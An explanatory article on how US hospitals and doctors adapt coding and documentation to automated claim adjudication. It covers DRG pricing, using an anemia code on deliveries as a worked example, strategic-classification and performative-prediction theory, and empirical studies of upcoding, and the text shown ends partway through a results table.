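# How healthcare providers adapt to automated claim decisions

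## How does a medical claim become a payment, and which steps are automated?

In the United States, hospitals and doctors (providers) normally get paid for treating an insured patient by sending a claim to the payer, which is a private insurer or a public program such as Medicare. The claim is a short coded record of the patient's conditions and the services delivered. The payer adjudicates the claim, meaning it pays, reduces or denies it, and software does much of this work. Providers learn how the software behaves from published rules and from claims that come back unpaid, and they adjust what they write, code and submit. Some of these adjustments make records more accurate, while others raise payment with no change in the patient or the care. It is hard to tell from the claim alone which has happened.

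The payer judges a claim without ever examining the patient. Clinicians write a medical record of care they have already given, and a coder or a program draws from it the codes that the payer receives. A payer that doubts the codes can ask for the record, but retrieving and reading records costs both sides money, so the system mostly relies on the codes.

### From the bedside to the coded claim

When a woman gives birth vaginally and loses more blood than usual, her obstetrician and nurses record the course of labor, the estimated blood loss, the laboratory results and any treatment. Many hospitals now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note, for part of this writing. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of insurers, health systems and technology firms, cites a survey of large health systems in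 which every respondent had adopted AI tools for documentation.

After discharge, a coder turns the patient's record into codes. Diagnosis codes come from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Hospitals report inpatient procedures in a companion set, ICD-10-PCS, while doctors and outpatient clinics use CPT, a list of services that the American Medical Association maintains. The principal diagnosis is the main reason for the admission, and the rest are secondary. Under the official coding guidelines, a secondary diagnosis belongs on the claim only if staff evaluated it, tested for it or treated it during the stay, or if it lengthened the stay or added to the nursing work.

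A coder may not infer a diagnosis from a laboratory value. If the chart shows a low hemoglobin result and an order for iron but no named condition, the coder sends the doctor a written query, and the doctor decides whether to add "acute blood loss anemia." If the doctor adds it, the guidelines let the coder assign the code based on that statement, without checking whether the patient met any clinical threshold. A code can therefore match the record and still be medically doubtful. Payers challenge such codes under the name of clinical validation, and many disputes over hospital bills are of this kind.

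Office and emergency visits follow another scheme, in which the clinician grades the visit from 1 to 5 with an evaluation and management (E/M) code, and payment rises with the grade. The grade for an office visit reflects either the total time the clinician spent on it that day or the complexity of the decisions. The grade for an emergency visit can reflect only complexity. Complexity depends on three elements: the problems addressed, the data reviewed, and the risk in the chosen treatment. Two of the three must reach a given level for the visit to qualify for it. Nobody outside the room can observe most of this, so the clinician's note has to serve as evidence. The Peterson Health Technology Institute observes that when documentation determines the bill, providers have a reason to document as completely as they can.

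For some care, the payer must also approve the treatment beforehand, which is called prior authorization. Scans and expensive drugs often need it, while an ordinary childbirth seldom does. Approval depends on medical necessity, the standard in law or policy that care must meet to be covered, and each plan writes its own version. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, four large insurers together require authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but only 3% of those codes need it at all four. Each round of submission costs the plan an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30.

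### Edits, pricing and the value of one diagnosis

The finished claim usually goes through a clearinghouse, a company that checks the format and routes the file to the right payer. The payer then applies the oldest kind of automation, fixed edits, which are yes-or-no rules that reject a duplicate, a claim for someone who was not enrolled on the date of service, or a code that does not fit the patient's age. Medicare's National Correct Coding Initiative adds lists of procedures that a provider may not bill together and caps on how many units of a service one patient can plausibly receive in a day. Edits involve no judgment, so the same claim always gets the same answer. Because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, publishes most of its edits, billing departments run them on their own computers before submitting claims.

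Pricing is also automatic, but here the software applies a formula. Medicare makes a single payment for most hospital stays, and a program called a grouper determines the amount by assigning the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG). Many DRGs belong to families with severity tiers. A single secondary diagnosis from Medicare's list of major complications or comorbidities (MCCs) puts a stay in the top tier. Without an MCC, a single secondary diagnosis from the list of ordinary complications or comorbidities (CCs) puts it in the middle tier, and a stay with neither goes in the bottom tier. For vaginal deliveries without sterilization or surgical clearing of the womb, CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.0 Definitions Manual* assigns DRG 805 to a stay with an MCC, 806 to a stay with a CC and 807 to a stay with neither.

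Each DRG has a relative weight, which compares the average cost of its cases with the average across all Medicare stays. The basic calculation is then:

payment = base rate × relative weight

The Wisconsin Hospital Association's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2027 Proposed Rule* (2026) lists a base rate of $6,752.61 for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. The matching weights and lengths of stay come from Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital*, a state pricing file that reprints Medicare's numbers.

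| DRG | Secondary diagnoses | Relative weight | Payment | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 807 | No CC or MCC | 0.6742 | $4,553 | 2.2 days |
| 806 | CC, no MCC | 0.7540 | $5,091 | 2.7 days |
| 805 | MCC | 1.0792 | $7,287 | 4.5 days |

D62, the ICD-10 code for anemia from sudden blood loss, counts as a CC. On a delivery with no other complication, it moves the stay from DRG 807 to DRG 806 and raises the payment by $539, or about 12%. It adds nothing if the claim already has another CC or an MCC. The obstetrician's fee is billed on a separate claim and doesn't change. The use of D62 is contested. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, an analysis of Blue Cross insurers' own claims, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent growth in its use for deliveries to coding rather than sicker mothers.

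In the real calculation, Medicare also adjusts the labor share of the base rate for local wages and adds a smaller rate for buildings and equipment, which brings the value of D62 to about $581. Teaching hospitals and hospitals with many poor patients get supplements. For an exceptionally costly stay, Medicare adds an outlier payment, normally 80% of the estimated cost above a threshold. It estimates that cost from the hospital's own charges and its past ratio of costs to charges. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) gives a base rate of about $6,849 for fiscal year 2027, based on the rule released in July. CMS has since issued a correction. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) has the new weights and the current lists of complications and their exceptions.

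Medicare covers few births, and its weights only illustrate what a commercial insurer would pay. Private insurers negotiate with each hospital. Some contracts use Medicare's DRGs with a higher base rate, while others use a different grouper, a daily rate or a percentage of charges. With Medicare's weights and a hypothetical base rate of $15,000, D62 would add $1,197 to the payment, but it would add nothing under a flat price per delivery.

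A hospital can do all of this arithmetic before it sends the claim. The grouper's logic is public, and coding software commonly displays the resulting DRG as the coder enters each diagnosis. Medicare calculates the weights from hospitals' past claims, and the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* gives fiscal year 2025 as the source for fiscal year 2027. If hospitals begin to add D62 to milder cases, the average cost of a stay in DRG 806 falls, and its weight should fall two years later. This slow correction applies to every hospital, including those whose coding never changed.

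### Review, denial, appeal and audit

Once the software has priced a claim, the payer can pay it or hold it for review. A statistical model helps the payer decide by estimating, from past claims and reviews, how likely the claim is to be wrong, fraudulent or out of line with similar ones. Such a model could flag a delivery coded D62 with no transfusion, from a hospital that uses the code far more than its neighbors. The score doesn't prove that the code is wrong for that patient, since many women with real anemia recover on iron alone. The payer uses the scores to rank claims and sets a cutoff for review, based partly on how many records its reviewers have time to read. Payers rarely publish these models, so providers have to work out what triggers a review from the claims that get stopped.

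Language models are the newest of these tools and, unlike the older ones, work on the text of the record itself. Given a chart and a coverage policy, a model can extract the hemoglobin results, compare them with the policy's criteria and draft a recommendation for a nurse or doctor. The Peterson Health Technology Institute lists provider tools that draft medical-necessity justifications, complete submission forms and write appeals, and insurer tools that sort requests by complexity and support the reviewer's decision. A language model's output can also depend on how the clinician phrased the note, so wording matters in a way it did not when software read only codes.

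A reviewer, with or without such help, may ask whether the care was medically necessary, meaning whether the patient needed it at all or needed it in a hospital. Some insurers were later sued over the algorithms they used for this decision. For a delivery, the dispute is more likely to be about the diagnosis. The payer can deny the claim outright or downcode it, which means paying for a cheaper code than the one billed. In the example, the reviewer removes D62 and the hospital receives the DRG 807 price.

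The provider or the patient can appeal a denial. Private plans must generally offer an internal appeal and then, for medical judgments, a review by an outside organization. Traditional Medicare has five levels of appeal, the last of them in federal court. Most denials are never appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version of Medicare, patients and providers appeal about 12% of denied prior authorization requests, and 82% of those appeals succeed, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute report. People presumably appeal their stronger cases, so 82% is not the error rate for all denials. Still, a provider who appeals has a good chance of winning, and a plan that denies a request usually doesn't have to defend its decision.

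Payers also reopen claims months or years after paying them, request the records and take money back. Medicare's recovery audit contractors, private firms that earn a percentage of what they recover, can generally look back three years. In a DRG audit, the reviewer removes any code that the record does not support, reruns the grouper and demands the difference, which for D62 would be the same $539. If nobody can show that the hospital knew the code was wrong, it typically owes the overpayment and perhaps some interest, but no fine. Repayment alone is a weak deterrent because if auditors caught one in five unsupported D62 codes, the hospital would still keep an average of $431 on each one, before the cost of handling the audits.

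### How much of this runs without a person?

The most familiar statistics measure how data reach the payer, not whether the payer processes them automatically. A claim that arrives electronically may still wait for a clerk. CAQH (2025), an industry organization, surveys health plans and providers every year about their paperwork, and the plans in its latest index cover 63% of insured Americans. It found that 98% of medical claims now reach the payer in fully electronic form. For prior authorization, the share is 40%, up from 31% two years earlier. For attachments, the records and other documents that support a claim or request, it is 24%, down from 32% the year before, after a cyberattack on the clearinghouse Change Healthcare disrupted electronic exchange across the country. Payers therefore receive the codes for nearly all claims fully electronically, but most of the supporting evidence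 does not arrive that way.

The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states in 2025, and 84% reported using AI or machine learning somewhere in their business, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). In the NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), the share "in production" is 62% for claims adjudication, 70% for fraud detection and 29% for prior authorization. The Kansas summary reports that 68% of companies selling individual major medical policies were using AI for prior authorization or exploring it. The two prior authorization percentages may not cover the same set of companies, but much of the difference is probably due to the Kansas figure including companies that were only exploring AI.

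DataSpring's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* (2025), a supplement to the CAQH survey, reports that 44% of medical plans use AI for prior authorization and 33% use it for claim payment. These figures deserve little weight because every percentage for medical plans is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that about nine plans answered.

A deeper problem with the AI surveys is that they count companies, not claims. An insurer that runs a model on one claim in a thousand looks the same as one that runs it on all of them. The measure needed is the auto-adjudication rate, the share of claims that software decides with no human involvement, but none of these surveys reports it. They also don't distinguish language models from simple statistical scores, although the two have little in common from a provider's point of view.

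According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, more than 50 health plans pledged in June 2025 that by 2027 they would answer at least 80% of electronic prior authorization requests in real time, provided the documentation is complete. CAQH reports that 40% of requests are electronic. At that share, meeting the target exactly would cover at most about a third of all requests. A federal rule also requires Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and some other plans to let providers' software look up authorization requirements and receive decisions electronically by January 1, 2027. With faster answers, providers will also learn sooner which submissions succeed.

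### Upcoding, correction, error and fraud

Suppose the share of deliveries coded with D62 doubles at one hospital in a year. Its doctors may have been treating the anemia without naming it, and now write the diagnosis down because the coding department queries them. This corrects earlier undercoding, so the bills go up but the new codes are right. Or the hospital may have begun adding D62 for women whose hemoglobin fell no further than it does after most births and who needed no attention for it. This is upcoding, which means billing a more severe or costly code than the patient's condition or care supports. A coder may also enter D62 by mistake for a woman whose chart describes long-standing iron deficiency. Honest errors like this lower some bills and raise others. The line on the claim is the same in all three cases, which is why there is a neutral term, coding intensity, for the severity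 recorded for a given group of patients whether or not the codes are correct.

Fraud depends on what the provider knew. The main federal statute, the False Claims Act, applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government need not prove a specific intent to defraud. A liable provider owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed, not what a reasonable person might have believed about an ambiguous rule. A hospital whose own staff thought a code was wrong therefore can't defend itself with a plausible reading of the rule that its lawyers find later. A separate criminal statute punishes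 knowing and willful schemes to defraud any health insurer, including private ones. Providers must also return Medicare overpayments, generally within 60 days of identifying them, and keeping the money can itself create liability under the False Claims Act.

When CMS introduced the current severity tiers for fiscal year 2008, it wrote that it saw nothing improper in hospitals taking full advantage of coding opportunities, as long as the documentation supported the codes. A hospital may therefore hire staff to query doctors about anemia, buy software that searches charts for missed diagnoses, and train its doctors in the terms coders need. It may not bill for a diagnosis that no clinician made or press a doctor to record one that the patient does not have.

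The hardest cases involve conditions with no agreed threshold. Every delivery causes some blood loss, and clinicians disagree about how far hemoglobin must fall before it counts as acute anemia. A hospital that applies the loosest defensible definition to every patient can raise its payments without anyone recording false information.

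## Why does a claims algorithm lose accuracy once providers learn how it decides?

A payer builds a claims algorithm from past claims, and the algorithm stays accurate only as long as new claims mean what the old ones meant. Suppose nearly every patient with a certain code used to be expensive to treat, so the payer predicts high costs from the code and pays more for it. Hospitals then have a reason to report the code for milder cases too, and eventually many patients with the code are cheap to treat. The same algorithm now overestimates their costs.

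The loss of accuracy is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the law with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books is a useful predictor until parents learn that schools use it and buy books nobody reads.

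### The payer moves first

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two moves, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The first player, here the payer, publishes a rule. The second player, here the provider, knows the rule and chooses what to report:

Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

In this formula, x is the claim that describes the patient truthfully, and y is any claim the provider could send instead. The rule f(y) equals +1 if the payer approves the claim and −1 if it denies it. The function c(x, y) measures what the provider gives up by sending y when the truth is x. The provider's best response, Δ(x), is the claim it actually sends. The payer's accuracy is the share of cases where its decision on Δ(x) matches the right decision for x.

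Suppose a payer approves an inpatient stay when the record supports a severity score of at least 60, and each extra point costs the hospital 0.1 to document. The hospital values an approval at +1 and a denial at −1, so it will add up to just under 20 points to turn a denial into an approval. Every patient with a true score above 40 then gets approved. A payer that knows these costs can raise the threshold to 80, so that only patients with a true score above 60 reach it. Hardt and colleagues prove that for a broad class of costs, a payer can learn this kind of rule from examples and get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy.

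The higher bar hurts honest hospitals. A patient with a true score of 70 qualifies, but her hospital must now add ten points to her record to get her stay approved. A hospital that refuses, or lacks the staff to do it, loses the payment. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) argue more generally in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that rules built only to resist gaming can be too strict and cause social harm.

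Hardt and colleagues compared their method with a standard classifier that ignores gaming, using 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half the reviews were spam. Their method was more accurate, even when there was little gaming and when they had misjudged how hard it was for spammers to change their reviews. The reviews were real, but the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing it. The method also relies on assumptions about how hard different changes are to make. The researchers show that without such assumptions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than similar rules.

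### How much one provider overstates

A claim is either approved or denied, but much of medical payment increases gradually. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg, et al., 2024) adapts the model to the share of patients for whom a company reports a diagnosis. It studies private insurers in Medicare, which report their members' diagnoses to the government and receive more for sicker members. The same math applies to a hospital that reports diagnoses to a payer.

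Let d be the reported rate of a diagnosis, and let the true rate be 0.05, or 5% of patients. To keep the numbers simple, payment equals d. The cost of overstating is λ(d − 0.05)², where λ (lambda) measures how strongly the provider is deterred from gaming. The provider picks the d that maximizes what is left:

U(d) = d − λ(d − 0.05)²

At the maximum, a slightly higher rate brings in exactly as much as it costs, so the derivative is zero:

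1 − 2λ(d − 0.05) = 0

d = 0.05 + 1/(2λ)

A provider with λ = 10 reports 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, twice the true rate. It keeps 0.075 after costs, compared with 0.05 for an honest report. If it reported 0.15, it would keep only 0.05, no more than an honest report would earn. A provider with λ = 20 reports 0.075.

The payer can now rely on the code much less. When everyone reported honestly, every coded patient had the condition, but at the first provider only half of them now do. The payer can't detect this from the reported rate, because a provider with a true rate of 0.075 and λ = 20 would also report 0.10. Chang and colleagues therefore try only to rank companies by their willingness to game, using comparisons of similar patients.

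In practice λ combines several things that hold a provider back, including the work of producing a record that supports the code (such as staff time for queries to doctors), the reluctance of coders and clinicians to write down something they don't believe, and the risk of an audit. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these in a simulated hospital, where the coder weighs the extra payment against the expected audit penalty and an ethical cost that grows with the exaggeration. Nobody has a good estimate of the total for real providers. Chang and colleagues note that penalties for upcoding are so rare that it's unclear how to put a number on the cost of fraud.

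Audit risk is the part a payer controls most directly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds it to the model as the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught. In the paper's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than getting away with it. If the lender catches 5% of false reports, misreporting costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant misreports. If it catches 40%, misreporting costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

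The same calculation applies to D62, the anemia code that adds $539 to the payment for a delivery. If auditors catch one unsupported code in five, and the hospital has no other costs and considers only profit, upcoding stays profitable until the loss on each detected code reaches $539 ÷ 0.2 = $2,695. The hospital would therefore have to face a penalty of about $2,156 on top of repaying the $539.

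Because the cost in Chang and colleagues' example is squared, the first small exaggeration adds almost no cost, so every provider overstates at least a little, however large its λ. That is plausible where payers pick outliers for review, because a hospital slightly above its neighbors attracts no attention. It's less plausible for a coder who refuses to enter a false code. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's main model, the chance of detection depends on which items a person fakes, not by how much, so a strong enough audit stops all faking.

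### Retraining can settle on the wrong answer

A payer that notices the drift will usually refit its model to newer claims. Providers wrote those claims in response to the old model, and they will respond to the new one too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this loop. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing predicted, as when a bank charges a risky borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the performative approach assumes only that the data change smoothly when the rule does, without modeling what each person wants.

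Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. They prove that repeated retraining converges to such a model if the penalty for prediction errors is smooth and curves upward by at least some minimum everywhere, and if the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, every outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining flips the prediction between 0 and 1 forever. A payer could get into a similar cycle by reviewing a code heavily until hospitals stop misusing it, then dropping the reviews because they no longer find anything.

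The hospital with λ = 10 is an example of how settling can happen. Suppose the condition adds $10,000 to the cost of care, all hospitals behave alike, and each year the payer sets its payment to the average extra cost of last year's coded patients. A lower payment makes upcoding less attractive, so the reported rate is 0.05 + p/20, where p is the payment as a fraction of $10,000.

| Round | Payment per coded patient | Reported rate | Coded patients who have the condition |
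|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 10.0% | 50% |
| 2 | $5,000 | 7.5% | 67% |
| 3 | $6,667 | 8.3% | 60% |
| 4 | $6,000 | 8.0% | 63% |
| Eventually | $6,180 | 8.1% | 62% |

At $6,180, the payer pays out exactly what the condition costs across all hospitals, so further retraining changes nothing. But a small hospital that codes honestly now gets $6,180 for each patient who costs it $10,000 extra. The payer's data don't show this shortfall, because its prediction is correct on average.

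Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish the stable model from the optimal one, which has the smallest error once everyone has responded to it. The two generally differ, but they are close when the response is weak and the error function meets certain mathematical conditions. In the hospital example, a payment of about $5,490 gives the smallest squared error, about 3% lower than at $6,180. The lower payment discourages some upcoding but leaves the honest hospital even worse off. Accuracy here refers only to the payer's predictions, so a payer could reach the optimum and still underpay the providers it most wants to keep.

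More recent work suggests that convergence is easier to achieve. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that learning methods reach stability if they have low regret, meaning that over time they do almost as well as the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that depend partly on a stable signal, such as the real quality of a video, and partly on the prediction itself. If the prediction's influence has strength 2, plain retraining doubles any deviation in every round. Adding a penalty on large predictions, with weight 4, shrinks the deviation to two fifths of its previous size each round. The model then settles on a scaled-down version of the stable signal.

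Hardt's result gives some reason for optimism about systems with strong feedback, but it doesn't directly apply to upcoding. It requires the best new prediction to be a fixed signal plus a multiple of the old prediction. Upcoding changes which patients the code describes, so the best new payment in the hospital example is 1/(1 + p), which doesn't have that form.

### Some adaptation is improvement

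So far, the provider could respond only by exaggerating. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can lead people to do what it is meant to encourage. Their example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone.

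Each shortcut raises its own score faster than studying does. But matching the effect of an hour of studying on both scores takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore weight the two scores so that studying is the best use of the student's time. If each shortcut added 5 points an hour, replacing an hour of studying would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a scheme can work exactly when shortcuts can't replace studying in less time, and that a weighted sum of the scores is then enough.

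A payer can encourage careful work by checking both the diagnosis and the treatment. Careful assessment of an anemic patient supports the diagnosis and also leads to the right treatment orders, while a stock sentence in the note supports only the diagnosis. But if supporting text becomes easy enough to produce, a rule that used to reward careful work can start to reward the text instead, even though the payer has changed nothing.

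Miller and colleagues call an adaptation gaming if it changes the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement if it also makes the true outcome better. In their example, a software company favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but it encourages people to pad their records if good engineers merely tend to contribute. The data on past applicants can look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome, so a payer can't do it from correlations in old claims.

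This definition doesn't fit medical coding well. If the true outcome is how sick the patient was on arrival, later coding can't change it, so every change in coding would count as gaming, even one that corrects earlier undercoding. Chang and colleagues' model leaves out such corrections because it starts from the truth and treats any difference from it as gaming. For claims, the useful comparison is between the code and the patient's actual condition.

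### Paying for what can be measured

Payment can also distort care without anyone writing anything false. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and teach the basic skills on the test instead.

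Holmstrom and Milgrom make the critics' argument precise with a home contractor who divides attention between two tasks. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the care that goes into it. The homeowner pays αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the strength of the bonus and β is a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If α is zero, the contractor does that much and has no reason to object to dividing it as the homeowner wishes. If α is at all positive, the contractor earns more by moving an hour from care to speed, and so puts all their attention into speed. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

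In an office visit, the note corresponds to the finishing date, and how well the doctor listened or thought corresponds to care. A doctor with twenty minutes per patient has a reason to spend less of that time on the patient and more on the note. A fuller note then no longer indicates more careful medicine, even if every word in it is true. Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework also includes activities that affect only the measure, such as manipulating accounting figures, so it covers upcoding too.

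The fixed-wage result is an extreme case. Medicare's DRG payment is already fixed once the category is settled, and a hospital that receives the same sum however much it does has a reason to do less. The more general finding is that a bonus for one task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it are hard to measure. Similarly, a payer that blocks only one response may push providers toward others. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, providers could change their coding, choice of patients, delays, effort and order of treatment. Stricter audits stopped the upcoding but more than doubled the selection of easy patients. The simulated providers follow programmed rules, so the simulation shows how providers could switch from one response to another, but not how much real hospitals do so.

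### Do billers know the rule, and do they optimize?

The basic model assumes that providers know the rule. They do know Medicare's grouper and most of its edits, and Chang and colleagues point out that the formula for paying private Medicare plans is also public. The models that select claims for review could be kept secret, but both Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan consider secrecy unreliable, because outsiders can learn a rule by watching its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders. A hospital chain sees many more denials than a two-doctor practice and can work out the pattern sooner.

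Secrecy can even increase the payer's errors. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by a factor γ (gamma). In the worst case, the decision-maker makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would with an open rule, or roughly ten times as many when γ is 0.9, because it is hard to anticipate how people will change their reports in response to outdated rules. The result covers only the worst case for decision-makers that don't randomize, so it doesn't show that a typical payer would do better by publishing its review model.

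Providers may also misjudge a rule they can see. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, found support in user studies for the idea that people misjudge how much each feature counts. They then put too much effort into some features and too little into others, which can help or hurt the decision-maker. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who don't fully understand the rule or how the features affect one another. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) questions whether the best-response model still describes people who follow a language model's advice.

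In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when a decision-maker wrongly expects people to calculate perfectly. They draw on prospect theory, the finding from psychology that people fear losses more than they value equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point and overweight small chances. As a result, some people give up on changes that would have benefited them. A payer that tightened its approval standard in expectation of those changes will reject honest claims, which Lv and colleagues call over-defense. Other people change more than the payer expected, so its precautions are too weak.

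Most of this evidence and theory concerns individuals. By contrast, a large hospital has coding specialists, pricing software and thousands of past claims to learn from, so it probably fits the assumption of a calculated response better than a loan applicant does. A small practice may respond more like the people in the user studies. If so, a payer that sets its rules for large hospitals will deny too many honest claims from small practices.

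The cost of gaming can also change. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies a decision-maker whose current rule affects the later cost of gaming in ways it can't fully predict. It cites earlier work by Sommer and colleagues on markets for services that help people alter their features. Medical billing has such a market, where consultants and software firms help providers find and document better-paid diagnoses. The more a diagnosis pays, the more worthwhile it is to build a tool for finding it, and each new tool makes later claims cheaper to support. If such tools cut a provider's λ from 20 to 10, its overstatement would double from 2.5 to 5 percentage points with no change in the payment rule.

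## Do hospitals record sicker patients when the payment formula rewards it?

Hospitals do record more severe illness when a payment formula pays more for it. Economists have found this in American data from the 1980s onward and in German data from 2003. Private insurers also record more severe illness when Medicare pays them according to their members' diagnoses. It is much less certain how much of the extra severity is false, because most studies rely on claims, which don't show whether a new code is accurate.

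### The 1988 price change

DRG prices normally follow costs, so sicker patients can raise both the price and the recorded severity. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, avoided this problem by studying a Medicare rule change that moved prices for a reason other than sicker patients.

In the mid-1980s, 40% of DRG codes came in pairs, according to NBER's research summary *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011). For example, one code for an irregular heartbeat covered patients who were at least 70 or had complications, and a lower-paying code covered younger patients without complications. Analysis suggested that patients without complications cost about the same at any age, so Medicare dropped the age rule in 1988 and recalculated the prices. Prices rose by an average of 11% for the higher-paying codes and fell by 6% for the lower-paying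 ones. If a pair had paid $4,000 and $3,000, those changes would bring the prices to $4,440 and $2,820, increasing the reward for recording a complication from $1,000 to $1,620.

Dafny studied a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Changes in Medicare's prices affected 43% of admissions. Hospitals moved patients into the higher-paying code in each pair of diagnosis codes, and did so more in pairs where the price gap had widened most. The recoding earned them an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year, and for-profit hospitals responded most strongly.

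Dafny found little evidence that costs, length of stay, surgery, intensive care or deaths changed for the affected diagnoses. Some of these should have changed if the patients had really been sicker, or if hospitals had treated them more intensively because of the higher price. Dafny also found little change in the number of admissions. Hospitals did spend the extra money on patients, but across all diagnoses rather than only the affected ones.

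The new rule also changed what hospitals needed to write down. Before 1988, a 75-year-old qualified for the top code on age alone, so a hospital lost nothing by leaving a complication off the claim. Afterwards, the patient qualified only if the hospital recorded a complication, so some of the recoding was probably hospitals listing complications they would previously have left out. Medicare had expected something similar when it first introduced DRGs, according to The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012), because hospitals had kept such poor records before. Better record-keeping alone doesn't explain why the recoding was heaviest where the price gap grew most, but hospitals may well have also looked harder for real complications when these paid more. Dafny's data can't rule that out.

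### Pneumonia, ownership and lawsuits

Hospitals can also choose between two similar diagnoses. Silverman and Skinner's 2001 working paper, *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (final version 2004), looked at pneumonia and respiratory infections, which are often hard to tell apart. Medicare paid about $2,000 more for a respiratory infection. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive DRG rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at hospitals that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership.

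Hospitals that change owners may also change which patients they treat and which services they offer, so the change in ownership may not explain all 37 points. Nonprofit hospitals upcoded too, and Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that they were almost as likely to do so as for-profit hospitals in markets with many for-profits.

The most telling result is that hospitals used the expensive diagnosis-related group (DRG) for respiratory infections significantly less after 1996, when several hospital chains faced lawsuits and bad publicity. Lawsuits don't change how many patients have these infections, so hospitals must have had some discretion over the earlier coding. But hospitals worried about lawsuits may also have avoided the expensive diagnosis for patients who really had it, so the drop doesn't measure how many of the earlier codes were false.

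### Five states, 2011 to 2019

*Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) examined how use of Medicare's top severity tier grew between 2011 and 2019. The data cover nearly 38 million stays, across all types of insurer, at 553 hospitals in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. The full databases for these states include almost a fifth of all American hospital stays.

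The researchers selected 239 DRG families that had more than one tier and didn't change during the period. For each family, they used stays from 2011 to fit a regression that predicted whether a stay would be in the top tier, based on the hospital and the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, insurer, earlier health and length of stay. They then applied the same equation to later years to estimate how many top-tier stays there would have been if hospitals had kept coding similar patients as they did in 2011.

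| Top-tier stays per 1,000 residents | 2011 | 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 17.2 | 24.2 | 7.0 (41%) |
| Predicted from patients and hospitals | 17.2 | 19.4 | 2.2 (13%) |
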